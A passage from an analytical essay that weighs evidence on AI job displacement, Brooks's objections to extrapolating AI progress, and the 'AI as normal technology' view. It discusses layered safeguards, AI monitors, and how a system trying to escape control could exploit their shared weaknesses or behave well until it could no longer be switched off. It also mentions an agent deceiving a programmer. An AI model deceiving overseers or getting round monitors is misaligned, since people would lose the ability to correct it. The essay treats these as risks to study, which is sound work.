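So far there is no sign of widespread job losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records from the company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the group most exposed to AI.

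Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15 percent in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

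Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they take education into account, and some of the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs predates generative AI. Their sample also overrepresents large firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes higher borrowing costs a less convincing explanation.

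The size of the gap is also easy to misread. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses national household survey data up to September 2026, finds that young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen relative to other jobs and to older workers. It also finds that the number of young people in exposed jobs has hardly changed, so the relative fall could come from growth elsewhere.

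A large fall in employment in one age group can also have little effect on total employment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) calculates that if workers under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs, a roughly 8 percent fall in their employment lowers the total by only about 2 percent. It finds no matching rise in unemployment among young workers in these occupations, which suggests that fewer young people are entering them.

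French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected generative AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, Genre and Parpais report for the Banque de France. The survey covered some 7,000 firms. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, mostly in support functions. But DG Trésor, the French treasury department, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly.

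The Canadian evidence is mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study from January, found that employment had generally grown since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers have had more trouble getting highly exposed jobs, but it measures this from 2019, three years before that release.

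Even if AI caused the entire American gap, that would be weak evidence of loss of control, because the gap concerns whether employers need certain young workers, which is only the first step in the displacement argument. Better evidence would be a sustained fall in labor's share of national income, or a large fall in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work. Researchers could also look for important decisions that officials no longer feel able to overrule. Stable employment is only mildly reassuring, since companies often deploy new technology slowly and the argument is mostly about machines more capable than today's.

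### Would people resist in time?

Displacement might provoke less resistance if young people are never hired than if workers are laid off en masse, because people who were never hired have no job to strike from and no single day on which they lose one. The philosopher Petr Jedlička nevertheless thinks that predictions of gradual decline badly underestimate how strongly people would react.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress and treat society as passive. He says that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People form opinions about a technology and organize against it, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who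 may be better at organizing. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect AI development, which could happen before any such AI exists.

The charge of assuming uninterrupted progress is only partly fair. His clearest quoted example, a model that "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions", comes from a paper by Ishizaki and Sugiyama on self-improving AI. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and includes protests and riots in her scenario. She also mentions negative feedback that might contain an escalating process, and calls for research on when that feedback would fail. But resistance never succeeds in the scenario. When citizens object to surveillance, the government watches them more closely, and the riots add to the chaos.

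Kulveit and colleagues also argue that noticing the problem may not be enough for people to push back successfully, because competition would keep rewarding automation while people's means of resisting grew weaker. Jedlička's own examples fit this worry. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. He also cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, but a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers.

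The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. People have the most power to resist while employers and governments still need them, which is also when the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička's idea that expectations alone could set off a reaction matters because people could then act before they lost that power. But he concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order.

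His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with global, permanent disempowerment, but governments differ in how they regulate AI and protect workers. The European Union might cushion job losses that the United States allowed, and the Chinese Communist Party might restrict AI to protect its own control. For displacement to become global, competition would have to force the more cautious countries to follow the others or leave them too weak to affect the outcome. Some would probably give way, but a few successful holdouts would be enough to show the rest that there was an alternative.

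## The roboticists' case against extrapolating

Both versions of the argument extend recent progress years into the future. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has criticized such extrapolation for more than a decade. He used to direct MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and he co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum. Brooks believes human-level AI is possible in principle and says he would not have entered the field otherwise, but he expects it to take far longer than most forecasters do.

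Brooks (2017) described seven mistakes that lead to bad predictions about AI. He was reacting partly to a news story's apparent prediction that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from 1 million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. By his count, no robots were doing those jobs at the time.

The mistakes are:

1. overestimating a technology's effects in the short run and underestimating them in the long run;
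2. treating future technology as magic;
3. inferring broad competence from a single performance;
4. reading too much into words like "learn", which cover many different abilities;
5. assuming that growth is exponential;
6. imagining one new invention in an otherwise unchanged world;
7. expecting new machines to spread quickly.

### Three ways an exponential fails

Brooks calls the fifth mistake "exponentialism". He says a forecast based on exponential growth can fail because the process reaches a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or the growth was never exponential.

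His example of a physical limit is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. He extrapolated ten years ahead from four data points, but the growth lasted about fifty years. The doubling time gradually lengthened to more than two years. The growth lasted because a digital circuit only has to detect whether a charge is there. Engineers could repeatedly halve the number of electrons and still get the same answer, until so few were left that quantum effects interfered.

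Machines that move heavy things cannot shrink in this way, because their loads stay the same. *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (Brooks, 2025) estimates that engineers had halved the currents in circuits about 22 times, a roughly 4-million-fold (2^22) reduction. Brooks guesses that today's machines for moving heavy things are at most four times as large as they need to be, which leaves room for two halvings. With only two, the bookkeeping machine in the earlier example would never have cost less than $30 an hour.

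A robot's cost depends only partly on its size, however. Mass production could make robots cheaper, and better software could make the same arm work faster, so the price of an hour's work might fall by much more than a factor of four. But Brooks has a good reason to doubt that the price would keep halving for decades. His argument applies more to warehouse workers than to accountants, because the software that would replace accountants needs only chips.

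Brooks's example of saturated demand is Apple's iPod. When he ran the MIT laboratory, he showed sponsors how quickly technology was changing by noting how much storage about $400 bought in each year's new model.

| Year | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage (GB) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

The figures fit an exponential with a doubling time of one year perfectly:

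storage = 10 × 2^(year − 2003) GB.

For 2017 the formula gives 10 × 2^14, or about 160,000 GB. The top iPhone that year held 256 GB and cost more than $400, so the forecast was more than 600 times too high. The best iPod held 128 GB, less than the 2007 model. Storage stopped growing once the device could hold any reasonable person's music collection.

No one could have predicted this from the five data points alone, but someone who had asked what customers wanted the storage for might have. Demand for AI has no such obvious ceiling, since a company that can automate some of its research will probably want to automate more. But if each doubling of capability costs much more than the last, customers may be unwilling to pay for it, and growth could slow even though they want better AI.

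Brooks thought AI progress belonged in the third category, growth that was never exponential. He called the success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, an isolated event. It took thirty years, and nobody predicted it. More such events might follow, but no law determines how often.

Separate breakthroughs can still add up to steady growth, though weak demand can end it. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay on S-curves, gives the airspeed record as an example. Propeller planes improved until they reached their limits, then jets replaced them and improved in turn. The record stalled at about 3,500 kilometers an hour because nobody was willing to pay for the next technology.

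### How long to expect a trend to last

Everyone in this debate agrees that exponential growth eventually ends. Astral Codex Ten argues that this offers little reassurance, because forecasters often expect the end too soon. One series of energy forecasts predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off sooner than they did. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school made a similar mistake with METR's time horizons.

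For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In a simple version, if a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

a / (a + s).

The essay dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that the era lasts at least two more years is then 7/9, or 78 percent, and the chance that it lasts at least seven more is 50 percent.

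Brooks's own examples show how rough the rule is. In 2007 the iPod trend was four years old, so Lindy's law would have given it an 80 percent chance of lasting another year and a 29 percent chance of lasting another ten, but it ended immediately. Moore's law lasted another fifty years, though even with six years of data the rule would have given that only about an 11 percent chance.

The essay concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some dangerous level should either explain what will stop it or accept the odds from Lindy's law. Brooks explains how exponentials fail, but he doesn't show that a particular limit is close, and he doesn't accept those odds either. People who expect a takeover, however, need the trend to last long enough, and a 50% chance of seven more years is far from certainty. They also need to explain what will sustain the trend.

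### Magic, competence and a world that stands still

Brooks argues that people cannot see the limits of a technology far beyond their own. Isaac Newton might see an iPhone play music, show films and do arithmetic, and still not guess that it needed recharging. When Brooks doubts that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it would be. He considers this reply an article of faith, because no evidence could count against it.

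This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that a superintelligent machine could do anything, but the takeover argument requires only that a machine be better than people at the abilities that decide a conflict. Deep Blue had many limits and still beat Kasparov. We also don't know what such a machine's limits would be, so it is hard to be confident that they would keep us safe.

Brooks's warning about performance and competence has a mixed record. A person who recognizes a photo of people playing Frisbee can also say whether a Frisbee is edible and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labeling systems of 2017 could not answer such questions. He made a similar point about the word "play". AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, could not adapt to a small change in the rules as a good human player would, and more than 100 scientists supported the program.

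Today's models can answer all of his Frisbee questions. In 2017 he also wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and he offered this as evidence that AI was a long way from being able to improve itself. AI systems now write and correct programs much longer than a page. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledged real progress in coding assistants, although he called the field narrow.

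The scorecard also has an example that supports his warning. In November 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi came down the steep street outside his house, where a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out past the truck. Brooks walked at the taxi until it backed up. It tried to pass twice more before it turned around, probably after a remote worker stepped in. He thinks the taxi could have injured the delivery driver, and that any human driver would have understood the situation. One incident is little evidence of how safe Waymo is, but it shows that a car that handles ordinary traffic well can still fail to handle a parked truck. Whether such failures make dominance less likely depends on which abilities are missing, because a system that is hopeless around delivery trucks could be excellent at finding security flaws.

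Brooks's sixth mistake, which bears most directly on takeover, is to imagine one advanced technology in an otherwise unchanged world. In the film *Blade Runner*, for example, a detective calls an almost perfectly human robot from a pay phone. Brooks thinks many warnings about AI make the same error by imagining a superintelligent machine in today's world. He expects people to deal with merely annoying machines first, then grumpy ones, then belligerent ones, long before any machine wants to destroy humanity. By then, he expects, people will have changed both the machines and the world around them.

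If Brooks is right, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong that people would get only one try. The incident Christiano described in Toronto fits Brooks's sequence quite well, since an agent that deceives a programmer is unpleasant but nowhere near murderous. But the stages might pass too quickly for the warning to help, as Christiano fears. Brooks also assumes that machines will look worse as they become more dangerous. If, as Bostrom warned, a dangerous system behaved well until people could no longer switch it off, the sequence might skip a stage.

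### Decades from demonstration to everyday use

Hardware often stays in use for decades. When Brooks wrote his essay, the US Air Force expected to fly B-52H bombers, introduced in 1961, until at least 2040. He had seen factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990. One large maker of factory control equipment told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

Software can spread slowly too. In a 2025 Newsweek interview, *The Myth Buster*, Brooks cites the internet's move to a new addressing system, IPv6. The move was supposed to take from 2001 to 2003, but in 2024 more than half of internet traffic still used the old system. Another example comes from his own research. In 1985 he and a French team independently found a way for a robot to correct its map when it returns to a place it has already visited. Brooks says in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that the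 method took thirty years to start becoming practical.

In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, sorted such delays into four stages.

| Stage | Time it takes | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Researchers published the first model of a neuron in 1943, and deep learning broke through in 2012 |
| Hype | Sometimes less than a year | "AI agents" went from no bus advertisements in San Francisco in mid-2025 to nearly all the AI ones a year later |
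| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more, even for software | The operating system Linux dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of wide use | Domestic electricity, air travel and shipping containers |

He thinks forecasters confuse the stages. Once a technology works in the laboratory, major improvements may arrive every six months, and people assume the economy will change at the same pace. If wide use of language models began in 2023, his figures imply that they would reshape the economy in the 2070s.

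When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the question. His examples are memorable cases he chose himself, and a fair test would need a larger sample that included technologies that spread quickly.

Some evidence points to faster adoption. Most of the larger French firms in the Banque de France survey were using generative AI little more than three years after ChatGPT came out. But the survey doesn't show that they had reorganized their work around it, so adoption may be quick while the economic changes that matter for displacement still take decades.

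A fast takeover might not depend on wide adoption. In *AI 2027*, the decisive systems work inside the company that built them, where everyone is eager to use them, so AI can speed up AI research before hospitals or factories adopt it. Brooks's examples are more relevant to the end of the scenario, when a robot economy develops within a few years.

### Two more roboticists

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, made a similar case in *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014), a reply to Kurzweil. He wrote that expecting computing power alone to produce intelligence is like expecting a pile of marble to become a cathedral without a design. He thought building robots as smart as people would require new theories of intelligence and of how minds develop in bodies.

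Winfield's deadline is still more than two years away, and his forecast may well hold for robots. But his reasoning is less convincing now, because language models gained broad abilities largely from more data and computing, without the theories he thought necessary. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, accepts that learning from data has outperformed carefully designed methods across AI and will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he questions how soon.

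Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, compares the data available for language and for robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model that handles text and images. Training a robot requires video matched with a record of the robot's movements, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year's worth. He writes that collecting a comparable amount at that rate would take 100,000 years.

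Neither simulation nor online video works well yet as a shortcut to robot training data. Simulation can teach a robot to walk or do a backflip, but it is unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover hand movements from it precisely enough. Goldberg would rather combine learning with traditional engineering to get robots into useful jobs, where they can collect data as they work. Robots at Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting packages.

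The figure of 100,000 years assumes that data collection never speeds up. If it started at one year's worth and doubled annually, the total after n years would be

2^n − 1,

which passes 100,000 in the seventeenth year. A fleet of 100,000 working robots would gather that much in a single year. Goldberg's argument is therefore a good reason to expect robots to lag behind chatbots, but a poor guide to how long the lag will last. Even seventeen years depends on an exponential that nobody has yet shown will continue.

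### Brooks's forecasts against events

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. The table lists five of them, with outcomes from his January scorecard and his July 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning appears between 2023 and 2027 | Language models filled that role in 2023 | Right about the date, but language models are a form of deep learning |
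| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| Electric cars reach 30 percent of US sales no earlier than 2027 | Less than 8.5 percent in 2025 | Almost certainly right |
| Robots deliver packages from a vehicle to inside the front door no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration by July 2026 | Almost certainly right |
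| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major city no earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Largely wrong |

Brooks classifies the last result as "hemming and hawing", his label for cases where a technology seems to have arrived but isn't what companies promised. Remote workers still help Waymo's cars when they get stuck, and passengers can't always choose exactly where to get out. These differences matter, especially for the cost of running the service. But a passenger in 2024 could ride across San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, about eight years before Brooks expected it.

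Most of Brooks's predictions say something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if progress is surprisingly fast. That makes them easier to get right than a forecast of an exact date. Still, he made them when many others were far more optimistic. He also tracks twenty predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. In his January scorecard, he concluded that he had also been slightly too optimistic overall.

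Brooks was most surprised by a piece of hardware, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calculates that the total grew 38 percent a year for eight years, doubling about every two years and two months. He had made no prediction about Falcon 9, and he calls this a very high growth rate for any complex technology. Large machines can evidently spread exponentially for a while if one determined company builds them and is its own biggest customer, as SpaceX is.

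His predictions about software have been less accurate. He told TechCrunch (2024) that it was a mistake to assume each new version of ChatGPT would bring the same kind of improvement, but later models have far surpassed GPT-4, particularly in programming and mathematics. In January 2025, in remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he said AI was not about to eliminate coding jobs or replace scientists. Both jobs still exist, but the AI Futures Project now expects AI to match the best AI researchers in 2027. His record is a good reason to doubt forecasts of robots in every home, but a much weaker one for doubting forecasts about work done on a computer.

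### Timing and outcome

Nearly all of this concerns when powerful AI will arrive and spread. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, made that criticism early on, arguing that Brooks confused how severe a risk is with how soon it will come. If AI as capable as people were 200 years away but a safe version would take 250 years, the long wait would not protect anyone.

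MIRI also thought Brooks was too sure of his own dates. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI as evidence that everyone was guessing, but then told people to relax because with spectacular luck we might have AI "with the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, replied that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident in either direction. MIRI compared predicting AI to predicting flight in 1850, when a long record of failed flying machines justified some skepticism but not confidence that success was centuries away.

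The first mistake Brooks describes even counts against a reassuring view of the long run. He thinks people usually overestimate a technology at first and underestimate it later, and that AI will probably follow this pattern. Exponential growth can also produce very large gains before it stops. Moore's law ran into a physical limit, but by then computers were everywhere. AI could likewise surpass people before it leveled off.

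Delay can still change the outcome. In the EconTalk podcast interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brooks argued that slow progress would give people time to adapt to AI's effects. This is a good answer to scenarios in which AI becomes unstoppable within months, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence through many small decisions. Slow deployment would give voters more time to object, but it would also make each step easier to accept.

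Some of Brooks's reasons for optimism don't depend on dates. He thinks a machine clever enough to subvert society would understand the harm it was doing, which is a claim about goals. He also thinks people reject machines they cannot override. He told Newsweek about hospitals where delivery robots blocked the corridors while staff were trying to save lives, so staff often switched them off and pushed them aside. Nurses can do that because they can carry the dishes and sheets themselves. A company that has laid off its accountants would find it much harder to switch off the software that replaced them.

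## The case that AI stays a tool people control

Brooks mostly argues that very capable machines are a long way off. Some AI researchers think people would stay in charge even if such machines arrived. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so they mostly accept the premise about growth. But they doubt that capability will turn into power over the world, and they think people would probably intervene.

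### Why better models change society slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages in the development and spread of AI. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion happens as its use spreads more widely, which may require new laws or reorganized workplaces. Faster progress in the laboratory speeds up invention but may do little to speed up the other three stages.

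Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Brooks's examples of slow deployment fit this pattern.

The risk of harmful mistakes slows the spread of AI further. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but that took more than two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game. Medicine has the same problem. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed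 antibiotics, so in testing its predictions partly repeated what doctors already knew.

Figures on AI use can also make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, less than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. These figures are old for this field.

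When AI speeds up only part of a process, the rest limits the gain. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI made discovery instant, the whole process would take seven years instead of ten, making it only about 1.4 times as fast. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in a 2017 essay for the magazine Backchannel, using "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can learn how cells age just by thinking about it, because the experiments take time.

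However, people can remove some bottlenecks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask how regulators might make drug testing faster. If AI discovered hundreds of promising drugs, patients and companies would press for faster testing. How long a bottleneck lasts therefore depends partly on how much people want what it delays.

Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to rule out an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. An AI system acting on its own wouldn't have to wait either. Their original essay also excludes military AI, a large omission because weapons are one of the most direct ways for software to gain physical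 power.

### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI alone with people who use AI, and they doubt that AI alone could be more intelligent in any useful sense.

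Narayanan and Kapoor treat the route to disaster as two steps, in which capability brings power and power then leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence usually consider the first step almost impossible to prevent, so they try to ensure that a powerful system would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from gaining that much power.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines can far outperform people at tasks such as chess, where rapid calculation decides the result, but they think few real-world tasks depend so heavily on calculation. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think skilled teams of forecasters are already close to the limit that chance places on accuracy.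 They also argue that existing persuasion experiments ask too little of people. In one study, some tests didn't require participants to give up anything, and others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant people aided by technology, and that better AI would improve those people's forecasts too.

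This reply assumes that the AI is loyal to the person using it. A person with a loyal AI should rarely do worse than the same AI alone, but a person whose AI has aims of its own loses its help when it is most needed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks machines need not have any drive to dominate, which would make the assumption safer. If an AI did have such aims, people would need help from other AI systems that did not share them.

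Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person paired with a chess program can hardly improve on its moves. If business or government became more like chess, people might keep the right to decide but have nothing useful to add. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting systems that can eventually substitute for people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for such a future.

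### No single scale and no special threshold

Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call squirrels more intelligent than people. He expected AI to produce many kinds of minds, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others. He also thought no general-purpose mind could match specialized ones at everything, because every design involves trade-offs.

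A machine can still lead on every dimension that matters. Suppose a contest for power depends on n abilities, such as research, persuasion and planning. Let a1 to an be the machine's levels and h1 to hn those of its human opponents. If the machine is ahead on each one, then

w1·a1 + … + wn·an > w1·h1 + … + wn·hn

for any positive weights w1 to wn. People could disagree completely about which abilities matter more, and the machine would still come out ahead. Kelly's argument is more useful when the machine leads on some of these abilities and trails on others, as current systems do. The outcome then depends on whether people can use the abilities in which they still lead to make up for the rest.

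Displacing people would not require one machine to have all of these abilities either. Kelly observed that machines as a class can beat people at physical feats such as running and lifting, although no single machine can do everything an average person can. Tractors replaced farm horses even though a tractor cannot eat grass or reproduce. A general AI system could also get around some of Kelly's trade-offs by using specialized programs, much as people use calculators.

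Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in AI's abilities, only in the resources devoted to them. METR's time horizons now provide some evidence of it, though they still aren't a true scale of ability. Kelly also asked why human intelligence could not be the maximum. AI already surpasses humans at chess and Go, and nobody has given a good reason why human ability should be the limit in science or strategy.

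The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues against the idea that progress will suddenly take off once machines reach human level. In an extract from his book *2062* published by Scroll.in, he compares faster computers to a dog with a sped-up brain, which would still think about squirrels and sticks, only faster. He also asks which human a machine would have to match, and why passing that person should be a tipping point. People might build a machine more intelligent than themselves that could not improve its own design. If there is a tipping point, it could be so far above human level that people could never build a machine that reached it.

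The example of a sped-up dog is a good argument against expecting intelligence from speed alone, but it doesn't apply well to a system that can already do research. If such a system worked ten times as fast as a person, it could do a decade's thinking in a year, although its experiments might still take just as long.

Human level also matters because people do AI research. A machine that matched good researchers could join them, and companies could run many copies. Walsh is right that this doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, a possibility Thorstad stresses. But machines could surpass people without one.

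Walsh's third argument is that doing a task well differs from getting better at learning. Deep Speech 2, built by the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people, but this did not improve its learning algorithm. Walsh wrote that nobody had yet built a self-improving machine. His argument is less reassuring now that AI systems write code and help with AI research. If the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up is right, AI already contributes a lot to its own development, though people still direct the work.

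### Many safeguards in place of perfect alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is aligning a model and then trusting it to make safety decisions. The other is having a person approve every action, which removes much of the benefit of automation. That person may start approving everything without looking, or their company may lose business to a competitor that skips the check.

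They prefer methods between these extremes, many of which engineers already use. Under the principle of least privilege, a system has access only to what it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a set limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Designers can make actions reversible, auditors can test a system before and during use, and simpler, more reliable AI can monitor a more capable model. The two researchers expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. In their *guide*, they say controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard.

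The strength of several safeguards together depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there are five, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all five miss the same action with probability

0.1^5 = 0.00001,

or one time in 100,000. If they share a weakness, such as relying on the same misleading record of what the system did, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Accidents don't look for shared weaknesses, but a system trying to escape control might. This is why methods from ordinary safety engineering may work less well against a capable opponent.

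Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test AI on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to stories in which a machine disastrously misreads a command, but a weaker one to Bostrom's worry that a system might behave well until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to catch it lying.

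Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They think it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already determined, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. Research might similarly show that the true risk of misalignment is zero. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events nobody can know in advance. But research might also show that the risk of misalignment is high, and a company could deploy a dangerous system before researchers had settled the matter.

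In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to encourage companies to keep AI under control, since unreliable AI is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety record and became the leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its license. Social media is their counterexample, because its harms are difficult to trace to a particular product and regulators acted slowly. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be more like social media than like a car crash, because no single event would mark the point at which voters stopped mattering.

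### Whether oversight can keep pace

Safeguards that work on today's models may fail on better ones, so oversight has to improve too. Suppose capability doubles every 4 months and oversight doubles every 6. After t months, the ratio between them has grown by a factor of

2^(t/4) / 2^(t/6) = 2^(t/12).

If capability grows 64-fold over two years and oversight grows 16-fold, the ratio of capability to oversight grows fourfold. A safety team's methods could improve exponentially while the team still fell further behind every month.

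The danger depends on how much oversight a more capable system needs. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as when a computer verifies a long mathematical proof. If capability grew 64-fold in two years and the oversight required grew only with its square root, the requirement would grow 8-fold, and a 16-fold improvement in oversight would be more than enough. But many tasks have no easy check. For example, a reviewer may have to repeat much of the work behind a long research report to tell whether it is honest.

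AI monitors could help by improving as fast as the systems they watch. People would then depend on one AI to tell them whether another was misbehaving, which is safe only if the two don't share faults. These doubling times are invented, and neither quantity has a true scale, but recent evidence is discouraging. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports tests for the UK AI Security Institute which found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than expected.

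Slow institutions also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They expect AI to spread slowly because laws and organizations change slowly, but many safeguards depend on those same laws and organizations. In their 2026 essay on government intervention, they favor resilience, meaning the ability of hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand and recover from harm. They prefer this to restricting access to powerful models because rivals can match the leaders within months. But they also call governments' resilience efforts so far underwhelming, and slow adoption helps only if someone uses the extra time to prepare.

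Their confidence also depends partly on how AI progresses. The original essay argues that economic effects would be slow even if research sped up without limit, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. The guide repeats this argument but concedes in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct unless a future break, such as self-improvement, makes AI's effects very different from those of the past. He still denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

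### Speed, scale and direction

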